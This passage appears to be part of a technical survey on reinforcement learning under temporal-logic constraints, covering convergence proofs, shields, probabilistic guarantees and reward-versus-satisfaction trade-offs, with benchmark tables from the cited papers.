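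The proof that the algorithm eventually returns only optimal policies combines the three sequences. Once p_k is at most p_min, a large enough N_k makes the policy ε_k-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ_k. If p_min is 0.001, p_k is small enough from stage 10. As in the proof for the sink method, there is a gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. If the gap is 0.02, any policy within ε_k of the best is exactly optimal from stage 6. Each policy from stage 10 on is then optimal with probability at least 1 − δ_k. The values of δ_k from stage 10 on add up to about 0.002, so there is at most a 0.2% chance that any of these policies is wrong. Since the sum of δ_k over all stages is finite, the algorithm returns only finitely many wrong policies with probability 1, whatever p_min and the gap are.

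Le and colleagues state in their theorem that every policy after some round is optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues describe this earlier result as convergence in value only, which is a weaker claim that the policies' satisfaction probabilities approach the best one. Palasamudram and colleagues' own result adds an account of when the policies become optimal, in terms of p_min and the gap. It also avoids a difficulty that Le and colleagues point out in an older proposal to guess ever larger mixing times. The mixing time depends on the tolerance ε, so it changes as ε shrinks, whereas p_min stays the same.

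Palasamudram and colleagues also derive a smallest possible gap from the number of states, the number of actions and the denominators of the transition probabilities. For 10 states, 2 actions and probabilities that are multiples of 1/10, this gap is about 10⁻⁵⁸, which ε_k reaches only at stage 193. The real gap is usually far larger, but a learner that doesn't know the environment can't rely on that.

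### Nine benchmarks

The values of N_k in the proof are far too large to use. Where runs of ten steps matter, the formula for stage 10 requires more than 10⁷⁰ samples of each relevant transition. For their experiments, Palasamudram and colleagues therefore used a version that the theorem doesn't cover, with a much smaller N_k, a shortcut for detecting loops, and a rule that stops training when the bounds no longer improve much.

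They ran it ten times on each of nine benchmarks, mostly models of network protocols and distributed algorithms:

| Benchmark | States | Best probability | Learned policy | Stage at which the policy settled | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus 2 | 272 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 397,467 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Firewire | 623 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 3,377,329 |
| IJ 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
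| IJ 10 | 1,023 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 822,547 |
| Pacman | 498 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| Dining Philosophers | 956 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |

The policies settled at a median stage of 2 and a mean of 2.3, which is encouraging but not what the theorem predicts. At stage 2 the algorithm assumes that no transition is rarer than 1 in 4, and it tolerates a shortfall of 0.25. The early success must come from the benchmarks, some of which are easy. On Zeroconf the best achievable probability is 0, so every policy is optimal. On Rabin 3 the agent saw only 3.9% of the states and still found a policy that succeeded every time. The number of stages is also a poor measure of effort, since stage 2 took about 35,000 samples on one benchmark and 569 million on another.

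### Why the learner cannot tell that it has finished

On Dining Philosophers, a standard problem about processes that share resources, the policy reached its final satisfaction probability at stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds began to converge only around stage 16. Between those stages, the policy was optimal but the bounds did not yet show it. Palasamudram and colleagues could tell that it was optimal because they knew the best possible probability was 1.

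Bounds that agree are not conclusive evidence either, because they are only reliable once p_k is at most p_min. In the paired environments with p = 0.000001, this first happens at stage 20. At stage 5, the algorithm assumes that every exit has a probability of at least 1/32, so it can treat g as a trap after trying each action a few hundred times without leaving. Both bounds then drop to 0, although the best satisfaction probability is 1. A rule that ends training when the bounds stop improving could end it there.

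A better stopping rule can't solve this in general. Consider a third environment where g has no exit, so every policy is equally good. A rule that always stops eventually must stop here too, say within N samples in 99% of runs. Now take the original two environments, with p so small that the agent almost certainly encounters no exit in N samples. The learner then receives the same data as in the third environment, so it stops with no evidence about which action is right, and in at least one of the two environments it returns the wrong policy in almost half of all runs. A rule that waits for an exit before stopping would never stop in the third environment.

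The three results therefore offer different things to a designer who has to decide when to end training:

| Result | What the designer must know about the probabilities | Guarantee | Reliable stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Nothing | Every policy after some unknown round is correct | None |
| Majumdar and colleagues | A lower bound on p_min | The average shortfall shrinks roughly like 1/√K | Stop when the bound on the average is small enough |
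| Palasamudram and colleagues | Nothing | Every policy after some unknown stage is correct | None |

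## Restricting actions while the agent learns

An algorithm that eventually returns only correct policies may still violate the requirement thousands of times while learning. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but a real robot can be wrecked in its first episode. Several methods use advance knowledge of the environment to restrict the agent's actions during learning, without changing the task reward.

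### Strategies that leave room for learning

In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu treat the environment as an opponent that takes turns with the agent. Before learning starts, a program computes a permissive strategy, which gives the agent a list of allowed actions at each point instead of a single one. Any strategy that chooses from these lists is winning, meaning that it satisfies the temporal-logic formula whatever the opponent does. The agent can therefore use a variant of Q-learning to find the choices with the highest worst-case reward.

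A permissive strategy must include every winning strategy that works without memory. A maximally permissive strategy must include every winning strategy, so restricting the agent to it reduces the achievable reward only as much as satisfying the formula requires.

For safety requirements such as G ¬hazard, a maximally permissive strategy exists whenever a winning strategy does. Any violation happens at a specific step, so an action is acceptable exactly when the agent can still avoid a violation afterwards. The program can allow all such actions because no sequence of them leads to a state where the opponent can force a violation.

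This doesn't work for "eventually". Wen and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, the agent earns 10 for every action, whether it stays or leaves. In the second, it earns nothing, but reaching this state satisfies the formula. Leaving after a thousand steps is a winning strategy, and so is leaving after a million. But a list that allows every such strategy also allows the agent to stay forever, which violates the formula. Any permissive strategy therefore has to limit how long the agent can stay, which excludes winning strategies that stay longer.

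With γ = 0.9, an agent that leaves on its nth action earns 100 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is 10 for n = 1, about 65 for n = 10 and about 88 for n = 20. Staying one step longer always earns more, so there is no optimal strategy. Wen and colleagues write instead that an optimal strategy would need infinite memory.

They measured the loss on a 3×3 grid, where a robot had to avoid another robot and keep returning to either of two corners. The first robot earned a reward of 1 whenever the two were diagonally adjacent, so its total discounted reward could not exceed 10. They compared a memoryless permissive strategy with versions that count the robot's moves since it last visited one of the two corners and force it to return before the count reaches a limit.

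| Permissive strategy | Learned reward | Learning iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 5.74 | 200,000 |
| Counter limit of 4 | 8.09 | 190,000 |
| Counter limit of 10 | 9.46 | 830,000 |
| Counter limit of 20 | 9.86 | 5,340,000 |

The counter replaces the "again and again" requirement with a deadline. A deadline is a safety requirement, so it has a maximally permissive strategy. A later deadline excludes fewer strategies but adds states to the product. Raising the deadline from 10 to 20 increased the reward by about 4% but took more than six times as many iterations.

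### How a shield works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) covers only safety requirements. It restricts the agent's actions with a shield, a finite-state machine that is separate from the learner and can run alongside any learning algorithm. A program computes the shield from the temporal-logic formula for the requirement and an abstraction, which is a coarse model of what the environment can do. The abstraction doesn't need probabilities, but it must include everything that can happen in the environment.

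Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when a valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The program builds the shield by solving a safety game:

1. It pairs the automaton for the formula with the abstraction. For the tank, this gives a game with 602 states. In each turn, the environment picks an observation and the agent then picks an action.
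2. It marks every state in which the formula is already violated as lost.
3. It also marks a state as lost if the environment can pick an observation after which every action leads to a lost state. It repeats this step until it finds no more.
4. In each remaining state, the shield allows exactly the actions that lead to another remaining state.

The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is still within the limit, but opening the valve could add 6 litres before the agent is allowed to close it.

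If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, such as filling the tank at 3 litres per second, the game counts as won and the shield stops blocking actions. The guarantee therefore holds only if the abstraction covers everything the environment does.

The designer can place the shield before or after the learner. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the learner's choice and replaces it only if it is unsafe. The learner can also give a post-posed shield a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. If no ranked action is safe, many shields pick a safe action at random or use a fixed fallback. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) instead describes a shield that simulates the safe options a few steps ahead and picks among them by predicted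 reward. In the paper's grid worlds, even a short simulation could be enough to find the best path.

After a correction, the learner also has to update its table for the action it originally chose. It can record a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. The second option can give an unsafe action the same value as the safe one that replaced it, so the learner may keep choosing it. Even with penalties, the final policy may include unsafe actions, even if the agent never committed a violation during training. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep a post-posed shield running after training.

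Q-learning still converges under its usual conditions, because the environment and the shield together form an ordinary MDP. The learner must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, unless the environment's state already determines which actions are safe. If the shield picks replacement actions at random, their probabilities must stay fixed throughout training. The learner then converges to a policy with the highest reward among those the shield allows. That policy may still fail at a task that the reward leaves out, like the delivery robot that never leaves its dock.

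### Learning curves with and without the shield

Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded learning in four settings:

| Setting | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Two grids with coloured regions to visit in order | Negative rewards from violations | No violations, and usually faster learning |
| Simulated car driving around a block | Improved, but still crashed at the end of training | Learned faster and never crashed |
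| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Similar score, with no protection against violations | Similar score, no violations |
| Water tank | Reached an optimal policy | Reached one in much less time |

Each shield for the grids, the car and the tank took 2 seconds or less to compute. On the smaller grid, an agent trained with a large penalty instead of a shield never reached the highest reward.

The faster learning has more than one cause. A shielded agent doesn't spend time learning what happens after a violation. Kalweit and colleagues found the same saving when they removed forbidden actions from the Q-learning update. On the grids, each correction also let the agent update several table entries at once, up to four if it ranked three actions. On the larger grid, only the version with three ranked actions and no penalties found the optimal path, and the other shielded versions settled on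 longer ones. So a shield alone didn't guarantee a better result, even though the abstractions for both grids were exact.

A coarser abstraction would have made the comparison less favourable. The shield blocks an action if any behaviour consistent with the abstraction could make a violation unavoidable, however unlikely that behaviour is. This can rule out every way to the goal, as with the dry route that carried a small risk of a splash. Other methods therefore allow a limited risk.

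### A required probability in every episode

*Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) lets the designer set the probability with which the agent must satisfy the formula in each episode, including the first. The formulas have deadlines, such as "collect a parcel within 20 steps and then deliver it within 20 more". Between the tasks the formula requires, the agent can pursue a separate reward.

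The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. For each action, it knows only which outcomes are possible and which have a probability of at least 1 − ε. Its distance d from completing the task is the smallest number of likely transitions that would complete it. The method also assumes that a single step can't increase d by more than one.

Suppose k steps remain and the agent heads straight for completion. Each slip uses up a step and may add one to the distance, so the agent can afford (k − d)/2 slips, rounded down. Its chance of finishing in time is therefore at least

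Σ C(k, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to (k − d)/2 rounded down

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to place i slips among k steps. With ε = 0.1 and a distance of 6, this bound is 93% with ten steps left, 81% with eight and 53% with six.

Before learning begins, a program goes through the time-product MDP, whose states combine the environment state, the automaton state and the time. It removes any action whose worst outcome could push the bound below the required probability. When no actions remain, the agent must move toward completing the task, so it explores only while it has time to spare.

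According to the theorem, this keeps the satisfaction probability above the required level in every episode, but the proof has a gap. Suppose a robot has four steps to reach a goal two cells away. A step toward the goal succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves the robot one cell back. The robot can also choose to step back, which always succeeds and earns a reward. The required probability is 0.63 and the bound at the start is 0.82, so the theorem applies.

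The pruning rule makes the robot begin by heading for the goal. If this step succeeds, the rule lets the robot step back for the reward, because it would then need only two successes in a row to reach the goal, which have a probability of 0.64. If the first step fails, the robot needs three successes in a row, which have a probability of 0.512. Its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.512 ≈ 0.614, which is below 0.63. Stepping back after a success gives up the higher chance of reaching the goal that would have offset the lower chance after a failure. The proof does not account for this because it assumes that the step from which the robot heads only for the goal is fixed in advance, when it depends on earlier slips.

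The tests did not reveal this problem. A simulated drone on an 8×8 grid had to collect a parcel, deliver it to one of two places and return to base within 62 steps. It earned rewards of up to 10 per step for watching certain cells. Its moves went wrong 10% of the time, but many of these errors did not take it further from its destination, so the bound was conservative.

| Assumed chance of a slip | Required probability | Episodes satisfied | Average reward late in training |
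|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.5 | 54.1% | 205.8 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.7 | 83.9% | 193.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 93.6% | 141.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 99.0% | 130.6 |

A more cautious model lowered the reward more than a stricter requirement did. Raising the required probability from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the reward by 6% when the assumed slip chance was correct, whereas doubling the assumed slip chance lowered it by about a third.

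Aksaray and colleagues also ran ordinary Q-learning. With a reward only for completing the delivery task, it eventually learned a shortest route but satisfied the formula in 36% of 400,000 training episodes, compared with 85% for the restricted learner in a similar run. With only the monitoring reward, the drone flew straight to the best cell and ignored the parcel. In other tests, each extra step of free time added about 7 points, so ignoring the parcel would probably earn more than 400 points per episode, at least twice what the restricted drone earned.

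### Switching between two policies

The time-product MDP for the drone has 9,548 states, although the grid has only 64 cells. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this growth by keeping two policies. One is fixed and always moves towards completing the task. The other ignores the formula and learns to maximise the reward on the original grid. The agent chooses between them at random before each episode. If it follows the first policy and completes the task early, it uses the remaining time to pursue the reward.

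The agent follows the task policy with probability

min(1, required probability / p_low)

where p_low is a lower confidence limit on that policy's success rate so far, calculated with a standard formula called the Wilson score interval. If the task policy has succeeded in 95 of 100 episodes, p_low is about 0.86 at the 99% level. For a required probability of 0.7, the agent then follows the task policy in 81% of episodes. After 9,500 successes in 10,000 episodes, this falls to 74%.

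The agent makes this choice before the episode starts, so good luck during the episode can't lead it to take more risk. The guarantee requires the task policy itself to succeed often enough from every starting state, which the designer can check in advance from the same partial knowledge as before. Lin and colleagues give two lower bounds for this check, one from a quick formula and one from a slower step-by-step calculation. For one starting state with 17 steps left, the formula gave 0.359 and the calculation gave 0.798. If the required probability were 0.7, a designer who used only the formula would wrongly conclude that the method might not work.

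Lin and colleagues say the guarantee holds "with high confidence". The 99% level applies to a single calculation of p_low, but the agent recalculates p_low after every episode in which it follows the task policy. Over a long training run, p_low will therefore sometimes be too high, though usually not by much.

In ten runs of 1,000 episodes on a similar delivery task, the switching agent collected more reward than the 2021 method. It satisfied the formula at close to the required rate, while the older method satisfied it more often than necessary. Overestimating the chance of a slip lowered the older method's reward but had little effect on the switching agent, which relies on its measured success rate.

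Some of that extra reward comes from episodes in which the agent doesn't attempt the task. This may be acceptable for deliveries, where a customer might care only about the average. It would be a poor way to avoid a hazard, since a robot required to avoid it with probability 0.7 could ignore the hazard in about a quarter of its episodes.

### Shields from estimated probabilities

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate the missing probabilities from data. They sample every action in every state and calculate a range of plausible values for each transition probability. Their shield assumes the worst values in these ranges. If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the method also needs a lower bound on p_min.

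The shield also tracks risk in a way that closes the gap in the 2021 proof. The agent starts with a violation budget, the probability of violation that the designer accepts. At each step, the agent assigns a new budget to every possible next state, and the expected new budget may not exceed the current one. In the four-step example, the budget is 0.37. After a failed first step, the chance of missing the goal is already 0.488, so the budget after a successful first step can be at most about 0.34. Stepping back would raise the chance of missing the goal to 0.36, so the shield blocks it.

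Worst-case ranges are wide when data are scarce. If an action has never slipped in 10 tries, the type of 95% interval used in the paper still allows a slip chance of up to 31%. After 1,000 tries without a slip, the limit is about 0.4%. In experiments on a streaming task, a grid and Pac-Man, shields built from few samples lowered the reward, and in some cases the ranges were too wide to build a shield at all. With up to 20,000 samples per action, the reward came close to that of a shield built from the true probabilities. Shields built from single best estimates often earned good rewards early but frequently broke the safety threshold. The measured rates of meeting the threshold are rough because they come from 15 test episodes for each of three training runs.

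The shield can protect the agent only after someone has collected the samples, which is harmless in a simulator but may be dangerous on a real robot. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the transition probabilities during Q-learning and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. The possible transitions are known in advance. The shield normally allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows those closest in safety to the safest action.

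In one study, a cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less cautious, because the shield can't distinguish dangerous actions from untested ones. The agent therefore ignores the shield whenever it explores at random, which is 5% of the time. This improves the shield but allows some violations during training.

In an environment where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, they compared the final policies over 100 runs:

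| Learner | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, with a penalty for violations | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive shield | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Shield with the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The two shields allowed about the same risk, but the agent earned less than half as much reward when the probabilities were unknown. Updates to the adaptive shield also disrupted learning in three of the five environments, where the reward dropped because the agent suddenly had different actions to choose from. The convergence argument of Alshiekh and colleagues assumes a fixed shield, so here it could apply only after the last update.

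The shield's lookahead also affected how often the agent violated the constraint. In another environment, the agent chose between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other more rewarding but with a risk at every step. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield allowed the risky road and 40% of episodes ended in a violation, compared with none when the lookahead was 100 steps.

Two recent methods use learned estimates of safety instead of a full model of the environment. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, estimate the chance that the agent will complete a whole multi-step action safely. In their navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with shields that check one step at a time, and the agents did the task equally well. *ProSh* (2025) gives a formal guarantee for deterministic environments, but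 the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned estimate, which is hardest to ensure early in training.

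## Maximising a task reward subject to an LTL constraint

Several policies often satisfy a formula equally well, and a designer may prefer the one that saves energy or collects extra parcels along the way. The agent then has both a formula and a task reward, and should find the policy with the highest expected reward among those with the highest satisfaction probability. In this lexicographic ranking, the reward only breaks ties. Unlike a shield, the methods in this section do not prevent violations during training.

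*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office. An electrical wire hangs in the corridor between rooms A and B. The robot can go from A to B through the other two rooms and return the same way, or it can try to fix the wire, which permanently disables the robot with probability 1/5. If the repair succeeds, the robot can patrol in a shorter loop.

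Suppose each corridor takes ten steps, each completed round earns a reward of 1, and γ = 0.99. The safe patrol takes 60 steps per round and has an expected discounted return of 1.22. The loop takes 40 steps per round and has an expected return of 1.63, after accounting for the risk of the repair. An agent that learns from the reward alone will therefore choose to fix the wire and patrol forever with probability 0.8 instead of 1.

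### How a weighted sum can choose reward over satisfaction

The simplest way to combine the two objectives is to maximise R + λV, where R is the expected discounted task reward, V is a reward for satisfying the formula and λ is a weight. If V is the satisfaction probability, fixing the wire raises R by 0.41 and lowers V by 0.2, so the robot takes the safe route only if λ exceeds about 2.1. If the repair failed only 1% of the time, λ would have to exceed about 80. As with a penalty for entering water, the right value of λ depends on probabilities that the designer doesn't know.

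Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, prove that the formula comes first if

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε · (1 − γ))

Here R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a single step, and ε is the gap in V between the best policies and the next best. Two policies can differ in discounted reward by at most (R_max − R_min) / (1 − γ), so above this weight no gain in reward can make up for losing ε in V. For the patrol, the bound is 500, over 200 times the weight the robot needs. Such a large weight can make the task reward hard to learn, because small errors in the estimate of V outweigh real differences in R.

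A finite set of policies always has a gap ε, but a neural network's policies may not, because its action probabilities vary continuously and its policies can come arbitrarily close to the best V without reaching it. In practice, Shah and colleagues tune λ, for example by raising it until the agent satisfies the formula. They also use eventual discounting for V, so their bound applies to this estimate of the satisfaction probability, not to the probability itself.

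### An exact method for finite environments

*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses costs instead of rewards, and one of its examples shows how odd the costs can become when they have to replace the formula. A computer can send packets by a route where a hacker reads every packet and passes it on, or by a route where a hacker steals packets with probability p. Only the second route can satisfy "always safe". Let the long-run cost be R per step after a packet arrives and S per step after a theft. The first route then has an average cost of R, and the second has an average cost of pS + (1 − p)R. The second average is lower only if S < R, so to favour that route the designer has to assign a higher cost to a delivery than to a theft.

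Their method, LTL Constrained Planning (LCP), takes the formula as a separate input. It requires finitely many states and actions, positive costs, and a simulator that can sample any action in any state. The designer must also know a positive lower bound on the smallest non-zero transition probability, the assumption that makes guarantees possible despite rare transitions. LCP has four steps:

1. It samples every action in every state until it has very probably seen every possible transition. It then finds the accepting end components of the product, leaving out any action that might take the agent out of them.
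2. For each of these regions, it finds a policy with a low average cost that keeps returning to an accepting state.
3. It finds a policy for getting to the regions, first with the highest probability and then at the lowest cost. A run that gets stuck elsewhere would cost an unlimited amount, so LCP caps the cost, and the cap serves as the penalty for failure.
4. It joins the policies, so that the agent travels to a region and then follows the policy for that region.

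The second step needs some randomness. In the paper's example, an agent can take a two-step loop that costs 4 per step or a three-step loop through the accepting state that costs 18 in total. If the agent always takes the shorter loop, it violates the formula. If it takes the longer loop 1% of the time, it satisfies the formula with certainty at an average cost of 4.03 per step. Taking the longer loop even less often would lower the average further, so no memoryless policy both satisfies the formula and minimises the cost, but LCP can get as close to the minimum as the designer wants.

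With high probability, the final policy is within chosen tolerances of both the best satisfaction probability and the best cost. Halving the tolerance for satisfaction multiplies one term in the required number of samples by 16. In a Pac-Man task, the guarantee requires about 350 samples of each action in each state for the first step alone. LCP found a good policy after 11, though the guarantee doesn't cover a policy learned from so few. On this task, LCP's satisfaction probability approached 1 much faster than LCRL's, the logically-constrained Q-learning described earlier, even when LCRL had extra rewards for partial progress.

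A correct policy can still be very slow. Voloshin and colleagues warn that LCP's policy for walking back and forth between a coffee room and an office may take exponentially long to complete one loop, because the formula sets no deadline. The designer can add a deadline to the formula or choose costs that favour quick visits.

### Rewarding progress along accepting cycles

LCP can't sample every state of a continuous environment, so Shah and colleagues train a neural network on the weighted sum instead. With eventual discounting alone, the agent gets no reward for satisfying the formula until it reaches an accepting state, so it may find the task reward much sooner and learn to ignore the formula. Raising λ doesn't help until the agent has reached an accepting state, because before then λ multiplies a reward of 0.

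Their method, cycle experience replay (CyclER), rewards partial progress:

1. Before training, the program searches the automaton for accepting paths, which lead from the initial state to an accepting state, and accepting cycles, which lead from one accepting state to the next or back to the same one. It leaves out any with unnecessary loops.
2. The agent completes an episode, and the program records the automaton's transitions.
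3. The program works out what the episode would earn on each path or, after the first accepting visit, on each cycle. If a path or cycle has n transitions, each one earns 1/n, but only the first time the agent takes it since the last accepting visit.
4. At each accepting visit and at the end of the episode, the program finds the path or cycle with the highest total since the previous accepting visit. It assigns those rewards to the steps that earned them.
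5. The program applies eventual discounting and the weight λ, adds the task reward and updates the policy.

The limit of one reward per transition is needed because an agent could otherwise repeat part of an accepting cycle forever without reaching an accepting state. The agent's state includes a record of the transitions it has taken.

In FlatWorld, a simple two-dimensional environment, the agent must keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region while avoiding a blue one. Suppose it visits red and then green before the episode ends. An accepting path that requires all three regions at once gives a reward of 0, one that requires red and then green and yellow together gives 1/2, and one that requires red, green and yellow in turn gives 2/3. CyclER uses the third because its reward is highest, and it does this without using the fact that green and yellow don't overlap. However, an agent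 that has visited only red gets 1/2 from the second path, which can't be completed, instead of 1/3 from the third, so going on to green adds only 1/6.

A completed path or cycle earns 1 in total, the same as an accepting visit without CyclER, so the value of satisfying runs does not change. A failed run can gain credit for at most one unfinished cycle. If failed runs make at most M accepting visits, the scaled value of a policy exceeds its satisfaction probability by at most 1 − γᴹ⁺¹, where γ is the discount per accepting visit. With M = 5 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.059, compared with 0.049 without CyclER.

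If the designer can supply a robustness value, which here measures how close the agent is to making a proposition true, CyclER can also reward movement toward the next transition. Suppose the largest possible distance is 10 metres and the cycle has four transitions. Moving from 4 metres away from the next zone to 3 metres away earns 1/(10 × 4) = 0.025, and moving back loses the same amount. The proof covers only the version with fixed rewards of 1/n.

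### Results in three continuous environments

Shah and colleagues tested CyclER in FlatWorld and two simulated robot environments. In ZonesEnv, the robot must keep visiting four coloured zones, and it loses reward in hazard areas. In ButtonsEnv, it must keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles. FlatWorld and ButtonsEnv also contain bonus areas that earn task reward but don't help satisfy the formula.

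The main baseline, LCER, combines eventual discounting with imagined experience but gives no reward for partial progress. Two other baselines, TLTL and BHNR, use the robustness of the whole formula as a reward. The table gives the average number of accepting visits per run, followed by the average task reward, for the best policies found in training.

| Learner | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
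|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 / 45.3 | 1.8 / −27.8 | 2.6 / 30.4 |
| LCER | 0.0 / 103.4 | 0.0 / −3.8 | 0.0 / 118.8 |
| LCER without the task reward | 0.8 / 30.8 | 0.0 / −2.7 | 0.6 / 13.2 |
| TLTL | not tested | 0.0 / −4.0 | 0.0 / 9.6 |
| BHNR | not tested | 0.0 / −0.8 | 0.0 / 35.8 |

The experiments included no learner trained on the task reward alone. LCER comes closest, since it never reached an accepting state in any environment. In FlatWorld it found clusters of bonus areas and stayed there. Its average rewards were high but varied widely, with standard deviations of 77 in FlatWorld and 143 in ButtonsEnv. In ZonesEnv, CyclER had the lowest reward, probably because travelling between zones took the robot through hazards.

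A count of accepting visits is weaker evidence that an agent satisfies the formula than a satisfaction probability is. An agent that completes two rounds and then enters the blue region has violated the formula, but its two visits still count.

The task reward did affect CyclER's policy. Without it, the FlatWorld agent averaged 2.2 accepting visits and a reward of 27.4, compared with 2.0 visits and 45.3 with it. The size of this gain is uncertain, because a separate test with the same λ of 400 gave a reward of only 34.3. That test also showed how abruptly the weight can matter:

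| λ | Accepting visits | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

CyclER also has to compare every cycle, and the number of cycles can grow quickly. The automaton for ZonesEnv has only eight states but 44 accepting cycles. For a formula such as F G x with no measure of distance to x, CyclER has no intermediate steps to reward, so it gives the same reward as existing methods.

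### Collecting the reward first and satisfying the formula later

An ω-regular reward machine is a reward machine with some transitions marked as accepting. The agent must first maximise the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often, and then maximise the discounted reward that the machine outputs.

Hahn and colleagues prove that a best policy may not exist, for the same reason as in Wen and colleagues' two-state example. If the agent can always get a little more reward by waiting longer to satisfy the formula, it can come arbitrarily close to the upper limit but never reach it.

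Their learning method therefore has two phases. In the first, the agent collects the machine's rewards without discounting, but after every step it moves to the second phase with probability 1 − γ. The chance of still being in the first phase falls at the same rate as a discounted reward would. The second phase is the sink method described earlier, with a reward of f for reaching the sink. The total is approximately

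discounted reward + f × satisfaction probability

This is again a weighted sum, and f must be large compared with the ratio of the greatest possible difference in discounted reward to the gap in satisfaction probability. With finitely many states, this gap always exists, but the designer doesn't know its size.

Because the switch can come at any time, the agent must keep the formula satisfiable throughout the first phase. In the office, it can't fix the wire and count on patrolling later. After training, the designer replaces the random switch with a fixed one. With γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards after step 459 total less than 1% of the maximum, so the agent can switch to pursuing only the formula at that step.

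Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning on nine small models and checked the learned values against exact calculations. Learning the office patrol took 350,000 episodes and about 165 seconds, and the robot learned to avoid the wire. For this model f = 10 was enough, but another model needed f = 500.

Switching permanently to satisfying the formula makes less sense if the task reward matters indefinitely. Kazemi and colleagues instead give the formula priority over average reward. In their example, the agent earns 1 per step in one room but has to visit another room infinitely often. If it stays in the first room for k reward-earning steps between visits, it averages k/(k + 2), or 0.98 for k = 98. It could reach an average of 1 by staying longer before each successive visit, but this would require unlimited memory.

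Their reward machine interrupts the agent at random, and the agent then receives a penalty at every step until it takes an accepting transition. After that, it can return to the task reward. With an interruption probability of 0.01 per step, the agent pursues the task reward for an average of 100 steps between interruptions. Like their method for a formula alone, the reward machine can't handle a requirement such as G ¬hazard.

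### When no policy can satisfy the formula

If a robot must keep visiting two bases and flooding cuts one off, every policy satisfies the task with probability 0. All policies are then equally correct, including one that never visits the base it can still reach. In *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton*, Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021) instead look for the policy that comes closest to fulfilling the task.

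At each step in their relaxed product MDP, the agent chooses both an action and the labels that the automaton reads. It can therefore pretend to be at the flooded base, but it pays a violation cost. This cost is based on how many propositions would have to change for the real labels to allow the automaton's transition. The learner receives

accepting reward − β × violation cost

Meeting the accepting condition takes priority over keeping the violation cost low. The agent can always meet the accepting condition by pretending to satisfy the formula, so only the violation cost makes the policy follow the real task. The run satisfies the original formula only if the total violation cost is 0.

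The weight β can therefore be too low or too high. Suppose a real round of both bases takes eight steps and earns 10, or 1.25 per step. A robot that stays at the first base and pretends to visit the second completes a round in two steps and earns (10 − β)/2 per step. With almost no discounting, the robot will pretend even when the route is open unless β exceeds 7.5. If β exceeds 10, pretending has a negative net reward, so when the route is closed the robot has no reason to keep visiting the first base.

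In simulations on a 25-cell grid, the robot had to visit three bases and a supply station while avoiding cells that might contain obstacles. These cells surrounded one of the bases. The learned policy visited that base when the risk of obstacles was low and skipped it when the risk was high. Skipping is unacceptable for some requirements, so Cai and colleagues suggest dividing a task into a hard part that the agent must satisfy and a soft part that it may break.

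This learner has no separate task reward. *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) adds the cost of carrying out the plan as a third priority, after reaching a desired satisfaction probability and violating the formula as little as possible. It solves the problem with linked linear programs, which require known transition probabilities.

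The methods therefore behave differently when the formula conflicts with the reward or with the environment:

| Method | When satisfying the formula lowers the reward | When no policy can satisfy the formula |
|---|---|---|
| LCP | Satisfies the formula at close to the lowest cost | Has no basis for choosing, since every policy reaches the cost cap |
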